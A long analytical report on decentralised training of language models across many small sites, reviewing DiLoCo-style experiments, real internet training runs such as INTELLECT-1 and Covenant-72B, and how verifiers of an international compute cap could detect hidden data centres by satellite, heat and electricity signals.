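Charles and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of replicas, the loss penalty from dispersed training shrinks as models get larger. With 8 replicas, it falls from 3.9 per cent at 35 million parameters to 1.1 per cent at 2.4 billion. To reach the same loss as a single cluster, the dispersed run needs 2.2 times as much compute at the smaller size and 1.25 times as much at the larger one. With 2 replicas, the penalty disappears.

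Other experiments show the same trend. Douillard and colleagues tested Streaming DiLoCo, which exchanges the model in fragments, with 2 replicas and 100 inner steps. The loss was 1.4 per cent higher than with standard training at 35 million parameters and 0.4 per cent higher at 4 billion. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 per cent, against 59.6 for standard training. With 4 replicas, the gap in loss fell from 3.7 per cent at 35 million parameters to 1.6 per cent at a billion.

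Sarfi and colleagues found an even steeper fall as models grew. With 16 replicas and 50 inner steps, DiLoCo's loss was 6.7 per cent higher than a single cluster's at 512 million parameters, but only 1.3 per cent higher at 2 billion (2.37 against 2.34). SparseLoCo reached 2.36. DiLoCo needed 3.5 times as much compute as a single cluster at the smaller size and about 1.3 times as much at the larger.

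Training for longer may also narrow the gap with standard training. Developers often use many more than 20 tokens per parameter because this yields a better model for its size. When Douillard and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model with 4 replicas on 25 billion tokens, the loss was 2.2 per cent higher than with standard training. With 250 billion tokens, it was 0.8 per cent higher. The 4-replica runs also used twice the batch size and half as many steps as the 2-replica runs, so the extra replicas do not account for the whole gap.

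Researchers have not settled why dispersing training should degrade larger models less. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues suggested, based on earlier work on merging models, that the weights of large models interfere less with one another when averaged. Charles and colleagues looked for a formula linking loss to model size and the number of replicas, but left a theoretical explanation as an open problem.

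It is also unclear how far the trend continues. Charles and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas. The curve for 4 replicas crosses the curve for standard training at about 4 billion parameters, so the dispersed model should have had a slightly lower loss at 10 billion. Its loss was instead 0.3 per cent higher, almost the same penalty as at 2.4 and 4 billion. This may be because the team did not tune the settings of the two largest models individually. But the team describes its predictions as accurate to within a few percentage points of loss, a margin larger than the penalty itself, which is well below one point.

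The penalty also depends on the number of inner steps between synchronizations. Charles and colleagues tried up to 300 and found that larger models tolerated long intervals better. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, raising the number to 1,000 made little difference at 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt the models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. One variant of DiLoCo in that paper went from a perplexity of 19.4 at 100 inner steps to 23.2 at 500, and ordinary DiLoCo was only slightly better at each setting. Both findings can be true, because the papers cover different ranges and Charles and colleagues adjusted the outer step size for each interval. A state that synchronized only every 500 or 1,000 steps to cut traffic could not assume that its penalty would be as small as those measured at 30.

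### From 8 replicas to 10,000

A state that wants to hide a large run in small buildings needs both a large model and many replicas, which have opposite effects on the penalty. A larger model lowers the penalty for a given number of replicas, but it also requires more chips. If every site must stay small, more chips means more sites, and also more replicas unless neighbouring sites have links fast enough to share one.

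In the best-known estimate of this penalty, Epoch AI interprets the results of Charles and colleagues as showing that going from 1 replica to 8 is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. The results for the 550-million-parameter model give the same figure. Its loss rises by 2.0 per cent, from 2.645 to 2.698, and single-replica loss scales with compute to the power −0.048, so the equivalent cut in compute is a factor of 1.020^(1/0.048) ≈ 1.5.

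Epoch AI then extends this to 10,000 replicas, which it calls a naive calculation. It assumes that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the cost by another 1.5. Since 10,000 is 8 to the power 4.43, the cost is 1.5^4.43, or about 6 times the compute of a centralised run. For M replicas, the rule is

cost ≈ M^0.195

which gives 1.3 for 4 replicas, 1.8 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. Scher and Thiergart's illustrative 30 per cent therefore corresponds to only about 4 replicas. In the example of twenty hidden sites with 18,000 chips between them, matching a single-cluster run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 230 days, instead of 167 with a 30 per cent loss.

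If the rule held, dispersal would waste compute but would still work with any number of sites. A state with 100 times as many sites would get about 41 times as much useful compute. Epoch AI notes that a developer can compensate for the loss by training longer or using more chips.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Using the 35-million-parameter model, the same calculation gives a cost of 2.3 for 8 replicas and about 37 for 10,000. Using the 2.4-billion-parameter model, it gives 1.35 and about 4. The rule also assumes that the penalty for a given number of replicas is the same for every model size, but the measured penalty varies with model size. When Charles and colleagues tested formulas on results they had held back, one that let the effect of replicas vary with model size predicted those results better than a simple power law did.

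Experiments by Sarfi and colleagues partly test the rule beyond 8 replicas. Its prediction was too low for 32 replicas, where it gives a cost of 2.0 but DiLoCo's cost at 512 million parameters was about 5.3. It was too high for 16 replicas, where it gives 1.7 but the cost at 2 billion parameters was about 1.3. A figure of 6 for 10,000 replicas could therefore be several times too high or too low, and the right figure probably depends on model size, batch size and how often the sites exchange data.

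No controlled experiment has combined a large model with many replicas. The largest model tested had 10 billion parameters and was trained with at most 4 replicas, while the test with 128 replicas used a model of 178 million parameters. Training a 671-billion-parameter model at twenty sites would involve a model 67 times as large as the 10-billion-parameter one and five times as many replicas. Sarfi and colleagues write that an exact comparison with centralised training was not feasible even for a 72-billion-parameter model, because it would cost too much. A verifier therefore has measurements for a few replicas but only extrapolations for hundreds of sites.

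The measures of quality are narrow too. Loss predicts general ability fairly well, but the benchmarks in these papers are short multiple-choice tests, and small models score erratically on them. At 2 billion parameters, DiLoCo scored 2 points below standard training on HellaSwag and 2 points above it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. None of these comparisons covers programming or long chains of reasoning, which matter more for an agreement on dangerous capabilities.

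Most of the separation between replicas was also simulated. The Google teams ran all the replicas as parts of one program and calculated how long the exchanges would take on slower networks. This hardly affects the loss figures, because the arithmetic is the same however far apart the replicas are, as long as every message arrives on schedule. But the calculations leave out broken connections, failed machines and sites that fall behind, any of which could make a real dispersed run slower or its model worse.

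## How large the real multi-site runs have been

Runs between real locations face broken connections, failed machines and late sites, which simulated experiments leave out. Start-ups that pool chips from outside contributors have done most of these runs, over the public internet. Prime Intellect began with a small trial across two continents, described in *OpenDiLoCo* (2024). Its first large model was INTELLECT-1, described in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), and INTELLECT-2 followed in 2025. Nous Research trained Consilience, Pluralis Research trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, and Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B. Nvidia and Google have also reported runs between data centres.

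The compute figures in the table count six operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and four for the backward pass, which computes the gradient. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. Lidin and colleagues produced all three MMLU scores with the same procedure. Only the last two rows date from 2026.

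| Date | Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Sites | Links | MMLU | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2024 | OpenDiLoCo | 1.1 billion | – | – | 3 countries | hundreds of Mbps | – | Prime Intellect |
| Oct–Nov 2024 | INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 servers of 8 H100s, in up to 8 data centres | 0.5–4 Gbps | 32.7% | Prime Intellect |
| May 2025 | INTELLECT-2 (reinforcement learning) | 32 billion | – | – | over 800 machines and a central group | internet | – | Prime Intellect |
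| 2025 | Pluralis models | 8 billion; 7.5 billion | – | at least 6 × 10^22 (8 billion) | four regions; volunteers' machines | internet | – | Pluralis, Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | internet | 24.2% | Lidin and colleagues |
| 2025 | Nvidia's two-site run | 340 billion | – | – | 2 data centres, 1,000 km apart | – | – | Nvidia |
| Mar 2026 | Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 servers of 8 B200s | 500 Mbps down, 110 up | 67.1% | Covenant AI |
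| Apr 2026 | Google's four-region run | 12 billion | – | – | 4 US regions | 2–5 Gbps | – | Google |

### Servers scattered across the internet

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit numbers, which together cut traffic 400-fold. Each replica ran on one server with eight H100s. The servers trained separately for 38 minutes and then exchanged their changes. The exchange took longer when the servers were further apart, with a median of 103 seconds within the United States, 382 seconds between the United States and Europe, and 469 seconds once Asia joined. The chips were busy 96 per cent of the time in the American configuration and 83 per cent in the global one. A government with sites inside its own borders would probably come closer to the American figure.

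The links delivered less than their nominal speed. In a ring of 14 servers, each server has to send about 18.6 gigabytes per exchange, which took 469 seconds, an average of 0.3 Gbps. Jaghouar and colleagues found that fast connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, and some global exchanges took twice the median time. Their software kept measuring every link and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible.

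Servers also joined and left during the run. The software dropped any server that stayed silent for six seconds. Copying the current model to a new server took 30 to 60 minutes, and the team paused the whole run each time because servers that joined without a pause caused small jumps in the loss. Once, 4 of 12 servers dropped out together, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU in its team's own test. Meta's LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens in ordinary data centres, scored 35.1 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 per cent with 13 billion. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. These comparisons suggest that spreading the training across sites reduced the model's capability modestly, though the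 loss could be larger than it appears because the models' training data differed. The run was small enough that about 41 H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed could have done the same computation in the same 42 days.

Covenant-72B involved about eight times as much training. An average of 16.9 servers contributed at a time, and at least 70 different participants took part over the whole run. Each server trained alone for 20 minutes (30 inner steps), then exchanged sparse updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. At that pace, the run would have taken about 80 days without interruptions.

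The 70-second exchange is hard to reconcile with the stated link speed. With the compression that Lidin and colleagues report, each server's update is about 2 gigabytes. Downloading the updates of 19 other servers at 500 Mbps would take about ten minutes, and doing it in 70 seconds would require more than 4 Gbps. Perhaps each of a server's eight chips had its own 500 Mbps limit, or some of the transfer happened during the 20 minutes of training. If the exchange took ten minutes, the chips would have been busy only about two-thirds of the time.

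The model is the best evidence so far that training over the internet works at a useful size. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in 2023 with nearly twice as much compute, and 65.5 for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in a single cluster. On HellaSwag it came last of the three, with 80.6 per cent against 84.3 and 82.9. The three models differ in training data and methods, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of distributing the training. They do show that by 2026 scattered servers could train a model roughly as good as one a large company had trained in its data centres three years earlier.

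The operators had to adjust the run during training. Participation was lower than planned, so they held the size of the inner steps constant for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. When progress stalled at around 110,000 inner steps, they cut the size of the outer step from 1 to 0.65, which helped. A secret run would need people who can make such decisions, although not at every site.

Compute alone is a poor guide to a model's quality. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, yet it did worse on all seven tests in Lidin and colleagues' comparison, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. They tested a checkpoint from Consilience's first run and do not explain the result. The training data, the optimiser or the stage of training could be responsible. A verifier who knew only the size of this run would have badly overestimated the model.

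For a verifier, the most striking feature of these runs is how small each site is. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts and fall below the strictest proposed registration threshold, which is 16 H100s. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so a Covenant-72B server with eight B200s is roughly at that threshold. Small sites do limit the size of the model. The weights and AdamW optimizer state for about 120 billion parameters would fill the roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory on eight B200s.

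### How much training DiLoCoX-107B involved

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) claims the first decentralised training of a model with more than 100 billion parameters, which is larger than any model trained in the internet runs. The table leaves it out because the paper describes no separate locations. The researchers used 160 Nvidia A800s in 20 servers and imitated slow connections with software that limited traffic between replicas to 1 Gbps.

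The run was also very short. The 107-billion-parameter model took 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Qi and colleagues do not state the batch size, which is needed to calculate the run's total compute. At the reported speed of 3,728 tokens per second, the system performed about 2 × 10^20 FLOP a day. It would have needed 290 days to match the compute of INTELLECT-1 and more than six years to match that of Covenant-72B. If each step processed a million tokens, the whole run used about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 4 per cent of INTELLECT-1's compute.

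The paper's main result is a 357-fold speed-up over standard training, which processed only 10.4 tokens per second on the same throttled links. Even with the speed-up, the chips ran at only about 5 per cent of their rated speed. The final loss was 4.20, against 3.90 for standard training. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, but at nearly 8 per cent it is about twice the largest that Charles and colleagues measured. The experiment shows that software can split a model of this size into pipeline stages and update it over 1 Gbps links, but it is not evidence that anyone has trained a useful one this way.

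### Company runs, lost sites and mixed chips

Companies that train across several data centres have much better links and much larger sites. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model is the largest in the table, but splitting a cluster between two sites at best halves the size of the building a verifier has to find. Google's work is more relevant to small sites, because its newest method lets a run continue when some sites fail.

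Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, start from a weakness of earlier versions. In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, all replicas must reach each exchange before any can continue past it, so one broken site stops the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement as follows:

1. Each group of chips, which they call a learner, trains its own replica without waiting for the others. It counts the steps and tokens it has processed since it last received an update.
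2. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared weights in 24 fragments. It updates one fragment at each step, so every fragment gets a turn once in 24 steps.
3. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. In most of the experiments that minimum is one.
4. It then waits slightly longer, so that slower learners can still be included. This grace window fits inside the time that the learners spend on their next steps, so it costs nothing.
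5. The syncer combines the fragments from the learners that have reported, applies the outer step and sends the result back. Each learner replaces its old fragment when the new one arrives.

Learners count unequally in the fifth step. If a learner has processed T tokens in S steps since its last update, its weight is

w = T × (T / S)

A learner that takes twice as many steps as another, with the same batch size, gets twice the weight. A learner that is offline gets a weight of zero, and the others keep training. When it returns after a long outage, it copies the current state from another learner.

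To test this, the Google team simulated failures during real training. They assumed a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Standard training that drops broken chips and continues with the rest did useful work 58 per cent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners did so 88 per cent of the time. The 5-billion-parameter models produced by the two methods averaged 69.7 and 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks.

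A low-capability state would gain less from this. With 18,000 chips and the same failure rate per chip, a chip would fail only about every half-hour, and standard training would lose little time to repairs. The larger benefit to such a state would be that a power cut or a broken line at one site would no longer stop the others. Training would still depend on the syncer staying in contact with the learners. The syncer needs no AI chips, so its location would not have to look like an AI site.

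Decoupled DiLoCo also tolerates chips of different speeds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners, using two generations of Google's chips. The slowest learners were 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the team added an artificial variation of 10 per cent. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. When it waited for only one, with no grace window, they did useful work all the time, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 per cent. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 per cent with no loss of working time. A state that had acquired several types of chip in separate batches could therefore probably use them together.

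In another experiment, four learners trained throughout and up to twelve more joined for part of the run, as they would if their chips were free only at night. With all twelve extra learners, training took 62 per cent of the original time for the same total compute, and benchmark scores barely changed. Verifiers therefore could not rule out that chips with a legitimate daytime use also contribute to a larger run.

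Most of these results come from chips inside Google's own network, with simulated failures. The four-region run in the table is closer to the case that worries verifiers. It used links of 2 to 5 Gbps, which a government could easily match, but the 12-billion-parameter model it trained is far smaller than the frontier models an agreement would be meant to prevent.

### Starting from published weights

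Many developers publish their models' weights, so a state can build on existing models instead of training one from scratch. INTELLECT-2 started from the published weights of QwQ-32B, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning improved on that model. The contributors' machines therefore supplied only the last part of the compute that went into the result.

The last part of training can use little compute and still improve a model a lot. After pretraining INTELLECT-1, the same company trained it further on selected examples of good answers (fine-tuning). The most successful of 16 such runs made three passes over 2.4 billion tokens, which took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.7 per cent of the pretraining compute. After fine-tuning and some further steps, the model's score rose from 37.5 to 49.9 per cent on MMLU and from 8.1 to 38.6 per cent on a set of school mathematics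 problems. Some of the gain may only reflect practice in answering in the expected format. The team also used outputs from Meta's much larger Llama-3.1-405B, so part of the improvement came from compute that Meta had already used.

Published weights therefore make the compute used inside a country a weaker guide to the capability of the models it holds. A run too small to violate a cap on training compute could still produce a dangerous model if it started from a strong enough one. Dispersal would matter less, because the state might need only one modest site. Memory requirements still set a minimum of about 100 H100s for a model with 671 billion parameters.

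Reinforcement learning on a published model is also the easiest kind of training to spread across sites. But Prime Intellect used a centralised setup for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI thinks the success of that run prepares the way for larger decentralised ones, but the centralised setup suggests that a single cluster is still easier when secrecy and access to chips are not a problem.

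### The distance to the largest models

Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. The scale of such projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing about 5-fold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close around mid-2031.

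More recent growth looks slower. Compute rose about eightfold in the 16 months between the end of INTELLECT-1 and the publication of Covenant-72B, or roughly fivefold a year, no faster than frontier training compute grew. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but by Lidin and colleagues' figures, Covenant-72B also used less than twice the compute of Consilience. If Epoch AI's upper figure of 6 × 10^23 refers to Consilience, Covenant-72B did not set a record.

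Epoch AI bases its optimism about bandwidth partly on INTELLECT-1, which used only two simple techniques. If the run had sent only a quarter of its numbers, each in 4 bits, the same links could have supported training a model eight times as large, which would normally take about 64 times as much compute. Overlapping the exchanges with training might allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these changes would bring a run to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although nobody has tried combining them at that scale.

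Epoch AI's doubts are about whether the projects can gather enough chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the largest data centres held about 300,000 each, less than 2 per cent of the total. Much of the rest probably stood idle at times, but a network of volunteers can reach only a fraction of it. Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how large that fraction might be:

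- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. In 100 days, that speed would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4.
- Bitcoin's network pays its participants, and they have built equipment worth about $30 billion. Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, but the same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

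Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger than they were. It still expects them to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade, partly because frontier companies can afford data centres, which work better, and so have no reason to join.

Two of Epoch AI's figures need correcting, and both corrections strengthen its conclusion about volunteer networks. Epoch AI puts the speed of Covenant AI's network, the largest it found, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than the biggest data centres. The batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s on average, or 8 × 10^16 with all 20 servers, so the largest data centres were nearly 4,000 times faster. Epoch AI's own range for growth fits the lower speed, since Folding@home's peak is 30 times 8 × 10^16 but less than three times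 9 × 10^17. Epoch AI also says that the room for growth would last three to six years at the current rate of 20 times a year. At that rate, a 50- to 5,000-fold increase in training compute would take only one to three years, after which growth would have to slow.

### Why a state is different from a volunteer network

Most of Epoch AI's reasons do not apply to a government that owns its chips. A volunteer project has to attract and keep contributors. It must also guard against cheating, and both INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B needed elaborate systems for this. In Covenant-72B, a validator tested whether a contributor's update reduced the model's errors on the data assigned to that contributor, and gave low scores to updates that looked copied. A government that controls every site can do without all of this and can keep its machines running around the clock.

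The cost argument does not apply to states either, since a government that wants to avoid discovery may accept the waste. A verifier also cannot infer much about states from the growth rate of internet projects. A state's capacity depends on how many chips it can buy, and one large shipment could add more capacity than a decade of volunteer recruitment.

A country with a few thousand H100s could far exceed all the training done over the internet so far, but it would still be a long way from the frontier. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, about 170 H100s would equal the average speed of Covenant-72B's network, and about 6,000 would equal Folding@home's peak. In 100 days, 1,000 H100s could do seven times the Covenant-72B run's total computation, before any loss from spreading the chips across sites. Matching Epoch AI's figure for the largest models of 2025, roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP, would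 take about 170,000 H100s over the same period.

Epoch AI's main doubt, the shortage of chips, does apply to low-capability states. How much protection that shortage provides depends on the proposed cap. Covenant-72B used about half of 10^24 FLOP, where the strictest proposed caps begin, so twenty servers connected over the internet can already almost train at that level. The same run used about 1/200 of a 10^26 FLOP cap.

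A lack of practical skill may also hold some states back, since the teams behind these runs wrote much of their own software and fixed it as problems appeared. They have published a good deal of that work, including Prime Intellect's frameworks for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A state without a frontier developer would start with tools that did not exist in 2023, but its engineers would still have to make them work on its own chips and network links.

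None of these groups tried to hide their work. Prime Intellect showed INTELLECT-1's progress on a public dashboard, published a map of the servers and thanked its contributors by name. Covenant-72B ran on a public blockchain, and Lidin and colleagues used its records to count the participants. Every update passed through the storage service of Cloudflare, an American company. A secret run would have to do without public recruitment and probably without foreign cloud services, and these projects don't show how much that would slow it down. They also don't show how easily an outsider could find a site, because the participants had no reason to conceal their machines' power use, cooling or network traffic.

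## What can be seen at a single site

A verifier searching for an undeclared site can look for cooling equipment, measure heat, study electricity records or monitor data traffic. The first three signals all weaken as a site gets smaller, because they depend on how much power it draws.

### Cooling equipment seen from above

Epoch AI keeps a public survey of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* describes how its researchers recognise one in a satellite image. The cooling equipment, usually on the roof or the ground outside, appears as rectangular units with fans on top. The researchers also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory may be just as large but is unlikely to have this combination.

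The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the site uses. The researchers estimate the capacity of each unit from its type, fans and floor area, then multiply by the number of units. At a Google data centre in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. The method fails if they misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin they first took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

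Measuring a known site this way is easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an existing database. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, for instance, they searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre in Indiana. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, calls such images "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch" because up-to-date images are harder to obtain than old ones and a finished data centre changes little from month to month. An intelligence agency with its own satellites would have less trouble getting up-to-date images.

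Construction is easier to spot. The FAS study tracks a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where two construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the company announced the project. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines in spring 2025, when xAI had permits for 15. Overhead images can contradict an owner's account of a site. But the study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, which occupy a lot of land. Smaller data centres may be in existing buildings, where there may be no construction to see.

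### Where the 10-megawatt figure comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and doubtful below. Part of their case rests on the kind of cooling equipment that each size of site needs:

- A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large water-cooled plant, typically with cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of them beside such a small building stands out.
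- A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also serve hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

The remaining evidence is a test by Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published a program for telling data centres from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

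These results are consistent with a floor of 10 megawatts, but they are too few to show exactly where the floor is. The sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might have started to fail anywhere in that range. A program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites in the test, so the perfect score above 10 megawatts could also be based on a small sample.

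They also give no false-alarm rate, which inspectors would need to search a whole country. In a hypothetical country with 50,000 sizeable buildings, a program that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would send inspectors to 500 ordinary buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single open-research analysis. In their view, it shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but smaller sites might also be detectable with more effort or the methods of intelligence agencies. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They write that if a state actively conceals a site, verifiers cannot rule out even one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

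Some large data centres are hard to recognise even when nobody is hiding them. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as newer chips pack more power into the same space.

The number of chips that 10 megawatts can power is also changing. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would power about 12,400 H100-equivalents. If the detection floor stays at the same power, more efficient chips will allow more computing below it.

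### Heat, electricity and other signals

Infrared sensors measure heat directly. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run constantly while most buildings warm up and cool down. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that it describes as one of the largest in the United States. Each pixel covers a 3.5-metre square of ground, so a building of 2,000 square metres would cover about 160 pixels and a 12-metre container only two or three.

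Heat is especially useful for checking whether a known building is running. SynMax's blog post *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes flying a thermal drone over a 50-megawatt building with a reported start date of October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were in place but uniformly cold, so the data centre was not yet operating. Both companies knew where to point their sensors, and both sites were far above 10 megawatts, so neither example shows that a heat survey could find a small site in an unknown place. The Rockdale image also shows that a bitcoin mine can give off as much heat as an AI data centre.

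Electricity records could reveal a load that stays high day and night, and a utility would certainly notice one of 10 megawatts. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals have similar loads, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States that together can draw more than 10,000 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, the sites with similar loads also include hotels and cold stores, and at 100 kilowatts they include millions of American businesses.

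The comparison group could be much smaller in a low-capability state. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. That is fewer than seven per country on average, and since rich countries have most of them, many states may have only one or two. Inspectors could visit every known data centre of that size in such a state, along with its few large industrial users. This would be much harder at 100 kilowatts, where the estimate for data centres alone is 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide. The approach also needs the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records.

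Sensors for vibration, sound and electromagnetic emissions can help with underground sites, which are hidden from cameras. They have to be close to the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Internet monitoring offers little because a training cluster's heavy traffic stays on its internal network, and only a modest, irregular amount leaves the building.

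Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records because the two signals are independent. A building that looks ordinary may draw a suspicious amount of power. If each method had a 60 per cent chance of finding a site and their failures were unrelated, using both would find it 84 per cent of the time. For small sites, though, the failures are related. A 100-kilowatt site uses so little power that its electricity records are unremarkable and it needs little cooling, so both methods will probably miss it.

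Baker and colleagues consider satellite and infrared images most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors can settle many false alarms by looking inside a building that an analyst has flagged. The images alone cannot do this, and according to Scher and Thiergart, they are unlikely even to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Someone still has to flag the right building first, and for a site below the floor, the tip would more likely come from a whistleblower or sales records than from a satellite.

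### How much of the world's AI computing has been located

Epoch AI's survey is the largest public attempt to locate AI data centres. It started in November 2025 with 13 large sites in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. When the survey was smaller than it is now, it covered 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A later estimate puts its share of computing power at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent, and the survey has since grown to 96 sites.

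The 46 per cent share partly measures how much work the researchers have done, since it grew about threefold as they covered more sites. It is not the chance that a search would find a hidden site. The researchers prioritised the largest sites and mostly left out those that opened before 2024. The computing equipment at the 96 sites averages about 157 megawatts per site, more than fifteen times the supposed detection floor. The missing 54 per cent therefore includes many data centres that nobody has tried to hide and that the researchers have not yet looked for.

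A government agency could do better with more staff, classified images and informants. But the survey could draw on company announcements, local government permits and press coverage, which a verifier could not count on. Epoch AI notes that some sites will be too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A secret site would leave even fewer public traces.

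A fair test would need a region where the organisers already knew the location of every AI site, including the small ones. The searchers would work without this information, and the organisers would then count the sites they missed. Clymer's test comes closer to this than Epoch AI's survey, but four small sites are too few to estimate how often a search of a whole country would succeed.

### What one site below the floor can do

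Even without dispersed training, one site at the detection floor can carry out a large training run. An H100 has a rated speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, which Shavit rounds to 10^15. If 10,000 of them run at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, they perform

10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The total would double if the chips used 8-bit arithmetic and still reached 40 per cent of their rated speed. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs already use 8-bit numbers.

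The table applies the 16-bit calculation to the three site sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss and to the three levels at which the drafts they list would prohibit training.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Compute in 100 days | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
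| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

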